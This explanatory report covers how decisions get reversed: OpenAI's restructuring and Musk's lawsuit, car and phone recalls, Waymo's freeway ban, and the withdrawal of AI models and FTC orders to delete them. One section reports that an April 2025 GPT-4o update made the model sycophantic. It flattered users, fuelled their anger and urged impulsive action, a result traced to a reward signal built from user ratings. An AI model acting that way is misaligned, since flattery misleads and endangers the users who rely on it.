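The nonprofit could also end its own control, because the agreement lets its board decide whether to give up the Class N shares. All but two of its directors may also sit on the company's board, so they could have divided loyalties when making that decision. OpenAI must train these directors every year in their duties to each board, which is a modest safeguard.

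Even so, the attorneys general achieved more than most regulators who tried to reverse a decision later. OpenAI had proposed to end the nonprofit's control, and the attorneys general preserved it without a trial.

### What Musk asked for

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case, and filed a new one in federal court in August. He had donated $38 million by OpenAI's count, or about $45 million by some reports. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, then used it to make themselves rich. OpenAI replied that it had made no permanent promise and had spent his money "exactly as intended", according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026).

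In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring before a trial. Fortune (2025) reported that she offered an early trial that fall and suggested she would be inclined to stop the restructuring if Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. But the trial did not begin until late April 2026, six months after the restructuring closed.

Musk had also asked Bonta for permission to sue on California's behalf. Bonta refused in April 2025, according to OpenAI's court filing, *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the claims Musk had brought on behalf of the nonprofit, because he had no legal right to represent it.

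In January 2026 Musk asked for more than $100 billion for himself. His expert calculated the sum by multiplying OpenAI's value by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the fraction of the nonprofit's value that the expert credited to Musk's contributions. The nonprofit would have paid at least part of this sum, so a lawsuit about protecting a charity could have taken money from it.

Three weeks before the trial, Musk gave up any personal payment and asked the court for five orders instead (Musk, 2026, *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*). OpenAI (2026) objected to all five in a filing.

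| Musk's request | OpenAI's main objection |
|---|---|
| Make OpenAI follow its founding commitments on safety and open research, under the court's continuing supervision | A federal court would have to manage the company indefinitely and would displace the attorneys general |
| Remove Altman and Brockman from their positions | Under California law, only the attorney general, a director or enough members can seek a director's removal |
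| Make both men return their shares and other gains to the nonprofit | Musk's expert had never calculated their gains |
| Make Microsoft and others return their gains to the nonprofit | Musk had no right to sue on the nonprofit's behalf |
| Unwind the restructuring | Both attorneys general had approved it, and other parties had relied on it |

Up to $150 billion was at stake, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

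Musk's decision to seek money for the charity instead of himself improved his public argument, because the charity would benefit if he won. But it weakened his legal position, because the right to bring such a claim usually belongs to the attorney general.

Musk argued that a court could unwind the restructuring, citing the orders that required St. Luke's to separate from Saltzer and Jeld-Wen to sell a door business. Both are good evidence that judges can undo completed deals. But the FTC and Idaho had opposed St. Luke's purchase, whereas two attorneys general had agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring.

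### The court ruled only on timing

A limitation period is the time a person has to bring a claim. It protects people from defending old decisions after memories have faded and others have built on the result. The period often starts only when the injured person knew, or should have known, about the harm, so the trial depended largely on what Musk knew and when.

According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, Musk testified that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion. OpenAI pointed out that the for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft's first investment had been public since 2019. It also argued that Musk had pushed for a for-profit arm in 2017, provided he controlled it.

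Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, so the cut-off was August 2021. The American Bazaar also reports cut-offs of August 2022 for the unjust enrichment claim and November 2021 for the claim that Microsoft helped OpenAI's leaders breach the trust. If the jury had accepted Musk's account of when he learned of the harm, he might have met all three cut-offs.

On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

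Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust or enriched themselves unfairly. According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) repeats a CNBC report that the jury had found Altman and OpenAI "not liable", which suggests otherwise, but the article also explains that the jurors did not rule on the merits.

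There was evidence on both sides of the question they didn't reach. The Next Web describes a private journal entry from November 2017 in which Brockman admitted that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit if it planned to become a benefit corporation months later. Gonzalez Rogers had cited the entry when she allowed the case to go to trial. It suggests that OpenAI's leaders knew they had a problem, but it does not prove that Musk's donations created a legally binding trust.

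Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. No ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026. His chances look poor, because the decision against him rests on a finding of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it. Murray and Andhov expect any appeal to concern a narrow legal point, such as when a reasonable person in Musk's position should have realized that OpenAI had changed.

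### Why the deadline is a hard one for charities

Musk lost because he sued too long after the events he complained about. He did not have to show that anything was still true in 2026. The FTC lost its case against Meta for almost the opposite reason. It had no deadline, but it failed to prove that Meta was still a monopolist years later.

Suing in time is difficult when an organization changes gradually. In 2019 OpenAI had a cap on profits, a nonprofit in full control and no product comparable to ChatGPT. A donor who sued then would have met the deadline but had little evidence that the change would harm the mission. By 2024 the evidence was much better, but the limitation period had expired. Collingridge described the same problem in controlling technology, and a limitation period makes it worse by blocking late challenges entirely, when they would otherwise only become harder.

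Musk is not a very sympathetic example, though. He co-founded OpenAI and served as a director, he could afford lawyers, and the 2019 changes were public. He also started a competing company, xAI, in 2023, the year before he sued.

Musk could have challenged the October 2025 restructuring itself in time, but he hardly did. OpenAI disclosed the terms in September 2025. According to OpenAI's filing, Musk neither tried to stop the deal before it closed nor amended his complaint afterwards. His expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, said his concern was with "earlier" restructurings. Musk did not ask the court to unwind the 2025 deal until April 2026.

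Attorneys general have longer to sue. Section 12596 of California's Government Code gives the state's attorney general ten years to bring a case to enforce a charitable trust, so Bonta's successors would have until 2035 to challenge the 2025 restructuring. They would still have to explain why the state had agreed not to object to it.

### What unwinding would have required

If Musk had won, the judge would first have had to choose which of OpenAI's earlier structures to restore. One option was the structure of early October 2025, with a nonprofit in control and a cap on investors' returns. Musk wanted to go further and make OpenAI "a bona fide public charity", closer to what it had been before 2019.

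Restoring the cap would have meant replacing ordinary shares with interests that had limited returns. People who had bought shares since the restructuring had paid for unlimited returns, so they would have had a strong claim to a refund. OpenAI would also have had to renegotiate its employees' shares. Brockman testified that his stake alone was worth about $30 billion.

Turning OpenAI back into a pure charity would have been far more expensive. AP reported that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion by the time of the verdict. If the ownership percentages were unchanged, everyone other than the Foundation held shares worth about $630 billion. A judge might have made insiders who had broken their duties surrender their shares without payment. But a judge would have been very unlikely to do the same to employees and later investors who had done nothing wrong, and no charity could afford to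 buy them out.

Contracts were another obstacle to undoing the restructuring. As part of the deal, OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing but kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until the arrival of artificial general intelligence is verified, whichever comes first. A court that cancelled the restructuring would have had to decide which of these terms survived. Microsoft could reasonably have asked for its exclusivity back, but OpenAI might by then have signed contracts with other suppliers.

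None of this makes a reversal impossible. The restructuring changed who owned OpenAI, but it did not combine its computers or research teams with another company's, as a merger of two hospitals might combine theirs. The breakup of Standard Oil was similar in that a court could redistribute shares without altering any refineries. The most practical remedy would probably have been to compensate the Foundation with more shares, including some from any insiders who had broken their duties, which would have left the new structure in place.

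Even completely undoing the restructuring could not have recreated the lab that Musk helped found. OpenAI had kept the inner workings of its main models secret since GPT-3 in 2020, and competitors had built their own models. Ordering OpenAI to publish its research now would not show what would have happened if it had been open all along, and could conflict with its other founding commitment, to safety.

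### Does the new structure serve the mission?

OpenAI argues that a charity could never have paid for the research. The founders pledged $1 billion in 2015, but Microsoft alone later invested more than $13 billion. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that OpenAI "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations and described how its research could help solve social problems (OpenAI, 2025).

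As a result, the OpenAI Foundation held shares and rights to further shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The California Endowment, created by the Blue Cross conversion, has a little over $3 billion. The OpenAI Foundation gave away only about $41 million in 2025, but it held its new stake for just two months of that year.

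This is a strong argument for letting investors make a profit but a weaker one for removing the cap, because OpenAI had already raised billions of dollars from investors who could earn at most 100 times their money. A large endowment also doesn't show that the Foundation received enough, since charitable valuations vary widely, or that it will restrain the company when safety and profit conflict.

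In September 2026, Sam Altman ruled out selling OpenAI shares to the public that year because of concerns about AI safety. He said OpenAI had put up with its "incredibly complicated structure" so that it could make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

The delay is only slight evidence for his claim. Ma notes that OpenAI had been leaning toward a delay since June, when the share price of Musk's SpaceX fell sharply soon after its own listing. OpenAI may have waited only for business reasons. The claim would be more convincing if the safety committee had stopped a profitable product that managers wanted to release.

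The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The firing of Sam Altman in 2023 is a partial counterexample, since the nonprofit's board did try. But the board reinstated him within five days, even though employees and Microsoft had much less money at stake than they do now. The 2025 agreements strengthen the nonprofit's legal powers but give it no more leverage over staff who might threaten to leave.

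### Who should enforce a charity's purpose

Murray and Andhov think the lawsuit shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit rules. Most donors give too little to justify a lawsuit, and the few who can afford one may have other motives. Musk was a large donor, but also a competitor who would benefit if a court disrupted OpenAI. His case did make internal documents and sworn testimony public, which a quiet negotiation with an attorney general would not have done.

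If donors are poor enforcers, more depends on Jennings and Bonta, and critics have a reasonable case that the two attorneys general should revisit their agreements with OpenAI. They approved the restructuring before the trial, so they could now compare the testimony with what OpenAI told them. They could also ask for clearer standards, such as a requirement to report each time the safety committee considers delaying a model. The argument against reopening the agreements is that investors need to rely on a state's decision, and that companies will offer less in negotiations if they expect the state to demand more later. That argument would be much weaker if OpenAI had withheld something important.

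The timing of any intervention matters because OpenAI plans to list its shares. It filed confidential paperwork for the listing in June 2026, three weeks after the verdict, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). The listing has been ruled out for 2026 but could come in 2027, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. The 21-day notice rule covers a listing only if it changes who controls the company or reduces the nonprofit's special rights. Once pension funds and small investors own shares, an attorney general who tried to change the structure would have to justify it to them too.

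## Product recalls: airbags, phones and driverless cars

A dangerous product is harder to take back than OpenAI's restructuring would have been to unwind, because millions of people may have bought the product and some will have sold it on. A court unwinding the restructuring would have had to change what OpenAI's shares were worth, but it would have known who owned them. Carmakers began recalling Takata's airbag inflators in 2008 and were still replacing them ten years later. In June 2026 the driverless taxi company Waymo sent new software to all its recalled cars within two weeks, but by the autumn the cars were again driving into closed freeway lanes.

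### Six steps from defect to repair

A recall has to go through six steps, and a delay at any of them leaves people exposed to the defect:

1. Detect the defect, often by connecting accidents that at first look unrelated.
2. Establish the authority to act. American manufacturers usually announce a recall themselves, but a regulator can try to force one.
3. Identify which units have the defect.
4. Reach the people who have them.
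5. Supply a remedy, such as a repair, a replacement or a refund.
6. Confirm that owners have received it.

The usual measure of the last step is the completion rate, the share of recalled units that have been repaired, returned or disabled. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, publishes these rates once a manufacturer has filed eight quarterly reports, according to its *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates*. A figure from two years into a recall shows how many vehicles a company had fixed by then, but not how quickly.

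| | Takata airbags | Galaxy Note7 | Waymo on freeways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled in the US | About 50 million inflators | About 1.9 million phones | 4,488 cars |
| Who had them | Car owners, often not the first | Mostly the first buyers | Waymo itself |
| Remedy | A new inflator | A refund or a different phone | No freeway driving until a fix is ready |
| Hardest step | Supplying parts and reaching owners | Finding a safe replacement | Writing software that works |

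Refunding a returned product comes closer to restoring the original situation than most merger remedies do, because the buyer gets the money back and the manufacturer gets the product back. But a refund reverses only the sale, not any injury the buyer suffered.

### Takata: scarce parts and old cars

An airbag inflator is a small metal canister of propellant, which burns to fill the bag in a crash. Over several years, heat and humidity could damage the propellant in Takata's inflators until it burned too violently and burst the canister. By March 2018, the metal fragments had killed at least 22 people worldwide and hurt more than 180, according to Claims Journal (2018), an insurance news site.

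Because the propellant aged slowly, a dangerous inflator could have worked perfectly when the car was new. That made the defect hard to detect and its extent hard to judge, so the recall kept growing. Honda recalled the first cars in 2008. In April 2013, Toyota, Honda and Nissan recalled more than 3 million vehicles, Good Morning America reported. The American recall eventually covered about 37 million vehicles from 19 manufacturers, and Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, called it the largest and most complex in US history.

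Manufacturers could not make replacement inflators fast enough. An inflator designed for one model does not fit another, so even Takata's competitors with spare factory space had to design a new part for each model. NHTSA responded by ranking the cars by risk, with older cars and those in hot, humid regions first.

Rationing parts this way was sensible, but it meant the first inflators went to the people who were hardest to reach, because owners of older cars are much less likely to get a recall repair. Many had bought their cars second-hand and never received the manufacturer's letter. According to NHTSA, two carmakers found that 73 percent of the new addresses they turned up for cars were due to a change of owner. The agency discussed asking insurers, independent garages, auction houses and used-car dealers to help tell owners about the recall.

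By March 2018 carmakers had replaced about 21 million of the 50 million recalled airbag inflators, or 42 percent. Honda had replaced 70 percent of its inflators and Toyota 61 percent, so other companies were presumably much further behind. Some of the remaining 29 million were in cars that nobody drove any more, and carmakers have replaced many others since.

As in many of the late merger cases, the regulator had the legal power it needed. NHTSA can order a manufacturer to notify owners again when too few respond to a recall. But an inspector general's audit found that its staff were not verifying completion rates, according to Good Morning America, so they could easily have missed cases that needed a second letter.

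### Samsung's two recalls

Samsung began selling the Galaxy Note7 in the United States in August 2016. On September 15 it recalled about a million of the phones because the battery could overheat and catch fire, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Due to Serious Fire and Burn Hazards* (2016). The recall came about a month after the first sale, partly because the defect appeared early. Most of the phones were probably still with their first buyers, whom carriers and shops could contact.

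Owners could get a refund or a replacement, which could be another Note7. Some of the replacement phones also overheated, and Samsung stopped producing, selling and exchanging the model on October 10. Three days later it recalled every Note7 it had sold or exchanged in the United States, about 1.9 million phones including the million in the first recall, according to CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016).

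By then Samsung had received 96 reports of overheating in the United States, 23 of them since the first recall. The 96 included 13 reports of burns and 47 of property damage, according to the CPSC. Some of the 23 may have involved original phones that owners had not yet returned, so they do not measure how dangerous the replacements were. But some owners had clearly received replacements in the first recall that were also dangerous.

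Samsung's second offer was a refund or a different Samsung phone. This worked better because it did not depend on anyone understanding and repairing the fault. Carmakers in the Takata recall could not easily do the same, because they would have had to buy back 37 million vehicles over one faulty part.

People were still reluctant to return a phone that cost more than $850 and seemed to work. In *Statement From U.S. CPSC Chairman Elliot F. Kaye*, Kaye (2016) asked owners to respond "without delay". Owners came under more pressure when the US government banned the Note7 from flights and Samsung later used software updates to stop the remaining phones from charging.

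The flight ban made the phone inconvenient to own, and the updates made it almost useless. Samsung could disable phones without finding their owners because the phones were still connected to a network. Disabling them protected people nearby who hadn't chosen the risk, but it could also leave an owner with no other phone unable to call for help. That is a good reason to warn owners first and provide a substitute.

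Even a very high completion rate leaves many units behind when a product has sold well. Each percentage point of the Note7 recall represents 19,000 phones, so a 95 percent completion rate would have left 95,000 with their owners. The same rate for Takata would have left 2.5 million inflators unreplaced.

### When every car has the update

Software updates can make a recall much faster. In 2023 Tesla recalled cars over Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and sent them an update over the air. Owners did not have to visit a dealer, and Tesla had no parts to manufacture and few owners to chase. It still had to show that the update solved the problem, and NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether it had.

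Alphabet's Waymo has even more control than Tesla because it owns its taxis. In October 2025, after an incident in Georgia, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated its software on November 17 and said it believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

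NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) shows that every affected car already had the update when Waymo filed the recall on December 10, so the completion rate was 100 percent on the first day. But Axios reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had dealt with the issue. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating further incidents involving Austin's school buses in January 2026.

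In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars to determine whether the update had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The update may still have helped, because the period after it was longer and the school district was by then watching for violations. A fair test would compare violations per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the update.

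The completion rate would not show the difference, because it measures only how many cars received the remedy. That is usually enough for an airbag, since engineers can test the new inflator before they install it. Driving software has to handle situations its developers may not have anticipated, so regulators also need to know how the cars behave after the remedy. NHTSA's annual table would not help, because it leaves out equipment recalls, the category in which Waymo filed this one.

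### The construction zones

Waymo's trouble on freeways shows that a company can act quickly on a product it controls, but that doing so may achieve little. In April 2026 its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in six events. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes. On May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under active construction. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

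Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on June 8 to issue a recall. It began sending out new software on June 16 and had updated all its driverless cars by June 29, six weeks after the Bay Area incidents. The recall covered 3,871 cars, and Waymo did not have to write to any owners.

The problem returned within months. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, the company updated its software to reduce the risk. Three days later, three of its cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

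On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls. One concerned intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished the update for this problem before it filed. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, which Waymo still had no fix for on November 30, so it kept its cars off freeways.

Waymo had handled flooded roads in much the same way earlier in the year. By April 20 it had tightened the limits on driving in bad weather for every affected car, while its engineers were still working on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA. In both cases, access to the cars let the company remove a hazard quickly, but engineers still had to work out how to make the cars recognize it.

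Temporary limits like these have a big advantage over a traditional recall. If a carmaker tells the owner of a car with Takata airbags to stop driving it, the owner may have no way to get to work. Waymo's passengers could still take a slower route. A company that hosts an AI model on its own computers can likewise restrict the model while looking for a fix.

### How California acted in two days

Waymo and the state were both involved in the decision about California's freeways. On November 10, a day after the three cars drove into the closed lanes, another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from freeways on November 11.

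California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways by changing its deployment permit, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A company needs the state's continuing permission to run driverless cars, so the DMV could add a restriction without first winning a lawsuit. It also did not have to wait for an injury, and acted because it considered Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety".

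The permit also puts the burden of proof on the company. To return to freeways, Waymo must give the DMV enough evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Maryland's insurance commissioner had a similar advantage over CareFirst in 2003, because the companies had to justify their deal. The FTC, by contrast, had to prove its case against Meta while Meta kept Instagram.

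KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban covers testing as well as passenger trips. Waymo therefore cannot gather new evidence on the freeways where it has to prove itself. It can use simulations, closed tracks and roads in other states, but the DMV will have to judge how well those results apply to the banned freeways.

### Why a partial restriction helps

Until April 2026, California's DMV could only suspend or revoke the permit of a company that broke its rules, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). It can now limit the number of cars, their hours, their area or the types of road they use, or require a human safety driver.

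A regulator that can only shut a company down has a reason to hesitate. In August 2023 cars run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and collided with a fire truck. The DMV did not want to end the service, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car. The driverless car stopped, then moved again and dragged the person 20 feet.

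The DMV then took away Cruise's permit. The company never regained the right to operate without a human driver, and General Motors later stopped funding it. The power to limit which roads the cars used, or at what hours, might not have prevented that accident, which happened after the fleet had shrunk. But it would have let the DMV impose limits in August without Cruise's consent.

Cruise's permit was also at risk because the company, when showing officials its video of the crash, allegedly paused it before the part where the car dragged the pedestrian. A permit lets a regulator act quickly, but the regulator gets much of its evidence from the company. Until the new rules, the DMV learned about driverless cars stuck in traffic only from social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly. Companies must now report these events, along with crashes and certain system failures.

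An even faster new power lets local emergency officials declare an area off limits, and a company must then direct its driverless cars to leave within two minutes of getting the message, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). No one could have given such an order to the owners of cars with Takata airbags.

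Quick action can be mistaken. In October 2021 a test car from another company, Pony.ai, hit a road divider and a traffic sign after its driving system shut down. The DMV quickly revoked the company's permit. Federal officials later decided that Pony.ai's software fix was sufficient and that the three recalled cars did not need to leave the road permanently. By late 2022 the DMV had let the company resume testing with a safety driver. The revocation may still have been reasonable, since the DMV had to act before anyone had finished investigating.

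A mistake would do more harm with Waymo, which carries over a million passengers a month in California. Rivers notes that the company says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that also holds on freeways, some people who switch to an ordinary taxi will be less safe. This is a good argument for narrow restrictions, but cars with a low overall crash rate could still perform badly around construction sites, where the workers at risk have not chosen to ride in a driverless car.

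The DMV had reason to think that an order narrower than a freeway ban would not be enough, because the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective measures. Waymo could still run on city streets. The ban applied only in California, but Waymo stopped its freeway trips elsewhere too.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents that autumn, so the DMV stepped in before anyone was hurt. In 2023, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after one of the company's cars had dragged a pedestrian. The revocation could protect other pedestrians but could not undo that person's injuries.

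## Withdrawing AI models after release

A hosted model runs on a company's own computers and reaches users over a network, so the company can withdraw it as readily as Waymo took its taxis off freeways. In April 2025 OpenAI undid a bad update to ChatGPT in about 24 hours. Regulators who want a model deleted have moved much more slowly, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot get them back.

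### Four days of flattery

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and kept adjusting its personality. An April 2025 update made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The company released the update gradually from Thursday, April 24, to Friday. By Sunday it could see a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day because it wanted to avoid causing new faults.

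During training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more of the answers that score well. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

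None of OpenAI's tests before it released the GPT‑4o update measured sycophancy. Most results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, perhaps because it flattered them too. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

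Collingridge's dilemma was mild here because evidence of harm appeared within days, while reverting was still easy. If the harm had taken a year to appear, the old version might still have existed, but customers would have built their work around the new one.

### GPT-4o comes back, then goes

OpenAI learned about that kind of dependence four months later, when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT with no transition period. Willison (2025) explains in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that one aim was to spare people a confusing menu of models, since GPT-5 would choose a suitable one for them. Old conversations opened in GPT-5.

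Many users protested. Some relied on GPT-4o for creative work or emotional nuance and found its replacement worse at both. The next day Sam Altman promised to bring it back for Plus subscribers. By August 12 all paying users had it again, and he promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Restoring GPT-4o must have been easier because it had never left the API, the service other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models.

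There was a reasonable case for removing GPT-4o. The week before, OpenAI had said that the model sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependence. But Willison cites professor Casey Fiesler's point that people who already rely on a model for advice may suffer if they lose it without warning. The FTC faced a similar difficulty with Evanston's heart patients. In both cases, people's dependence was a stronger reason to manage the change carefully than to rule it out.

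On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Fifteen days is not obviously "plenty of notice". The company said that newer models now had the warmth that users had missed, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates users' attachment to the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users the previous August, so 0.1 percent could mean several hundred thousand people. Some of them started building their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

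The February removal did not affect the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The remaining API versions of GPT-4o will shut down on January 14, 2027, 17 months after the model first disappeared from ChatGPT. OpenAI gave developers three months' notice. In its policy, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, or less if safety or compliance requires it. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

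OpenAI made all these decisions itself, so they show what is technically possible rather than what a regulator could force an unwilling company to do. A provider that disagreed with an order could appeal, as Meta and Google did, and its model could keep running in the meantime.

### Orders to destroy a model

The FTC has sometimes required companies to delete models they built with data they should not have had. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the remedy that makes a company hand over unlawful profits. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a law article, dates the FTC's first use of it to 2019 and describes how regulators have since widened it.

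| | Everalbum, 2021 | WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Rite Aid, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | Users of a photo storage app | Children using a weight-loss app | Store cameras, employees' phones, news stories |
| What had to go | Photos from deactivated accounts, face data used without consent, models built from users' biometric data | Data illegally collected from children under 13, models built from it | Images, and any algorithms or products built from them |
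| Deadline | 30 days for photos, 90 for face data and models | 90 days for models | 45 days for images |
| Proof of compliance | Sworn statements | Sworn statement | Yearly certification by the chief executive |

Everalbum ran an app called Ever and used its customers' photos to develop face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required the company to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric data from those customers. Read literally, this covers a model even if only one customer's face was in its training data.

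The order against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had nearly the same wording, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). The FTC alleged that the companies had collected health data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission, and the companies paid $1.5 million. But the agency never claimed that Kurbo had trained a model on the data, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out. The part of the order about algorithms may therefore have destroyed nothing, though it showed other companies what they could lose.

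From 2012 to 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC says the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. False alarms were more likely in areas where Black and Asian residents were the largest group. The FTC therefore objected to how the system worked and how staff used it, as well as to the images it contained. The FTC also banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

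That ban matters more than the deletion, because without it Rite Aid could have bought a new system and repeated the same mistakes. The FTC also acted late, three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the technology, and no order could undo the public accusations of theft that customers had already faced.

### How anyone knows the model is gone

The FTC checks compliance mainly by making companies swear that they complied. Everalbum had to confirm each deletion under penalty of perjury and report in detail a year later. The company must also keep records, answer further questions within ten days, and let FTC staff interview employees who agree. The agency can also pose as a customer. The order lasts 20 years but doesn't require an outside expert to search the company's computers for leftover copies.

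A false statement would expose the company and its managers to serious penalties, so the system has some force. It works better for a small firm with a few models than for one with years of backups, experimental versions and copies at business partners. Rite Aid had 60 days to identify the third parties that had received its images and tell them to delete the files, according to the HIPAA Journal, but that instruction doesn't prove that they deleted them.

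Everalbum changed its name to Paravision in September 2021. In its 2022 report to the FTC, Paravision confirmed the deletions and said it was still selling face recognition, which it had trained on public datasets, photos of consenting employees and pictures bought abroad. It described its technology as among the best in the world. The order seems to have removed the customers' faces but left the company in the business it had used them to enter. Paravision kept its engineers, and presumably what they had learned from building the first models.

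### Why one dataset is so hard to remove

It would be gentler to remove the unlawful data from a model and keep the rest. The trouble is how training works. A model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and training changes them a little after each batch of examples:

*new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient(batch, old parameters)*

The gradient measures how the model's error on a batch of training data would change if each parameter moved slightly. Training subtracts a fraction of the gradient from the parameters to reduce that error. Each gradient depends on the current parameters, which depend on every earlier batch. Suppose an unlawful photo appears in batch 1,000. Without it, the parameters after that batch would have been slightly different, and so would the change from every later batch. The photo's influence isn't confined to a separate part of the finished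 model, so a developer can't remove it by subtracting its original contribution to batch 1,000's update.

Retraining from scratch without the photo removes its influence completely. That may be affordable for a small face-recognition model, but for a large chatbot it means repeating a very expensive computation. A developer that plans ahead can train separate parts on separate portions of the data, then retrain only the part trained on the deleted example, though this usually makes the model somewhat worse. Other methods use less computation, adjusting a finished model until the deleted data no longer seems to affect it. They are harder to trust, because a model that no longer repeats a text in response to one question may still repeat it in response to another.

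Destroying the whole model avoids the technical problem, but the remedy may be out of proportion to the harm. A judge might readily order it for a scoring tool that one company uses, but would probably hesitate to destroy a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users over the use of a few songs. The Supreme Court had a similar concern when it gave Standard Oil extra time to break up so that the country would not run short of oil.

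### Deletion since 2025

The FTC has become less keen on ordering companies to delete data and algorithms. In March 2026, commissioner Mark Meador called this among "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule it out, according to Hughes and Whitford (2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with OkCupid that required neither deletion nor payment.

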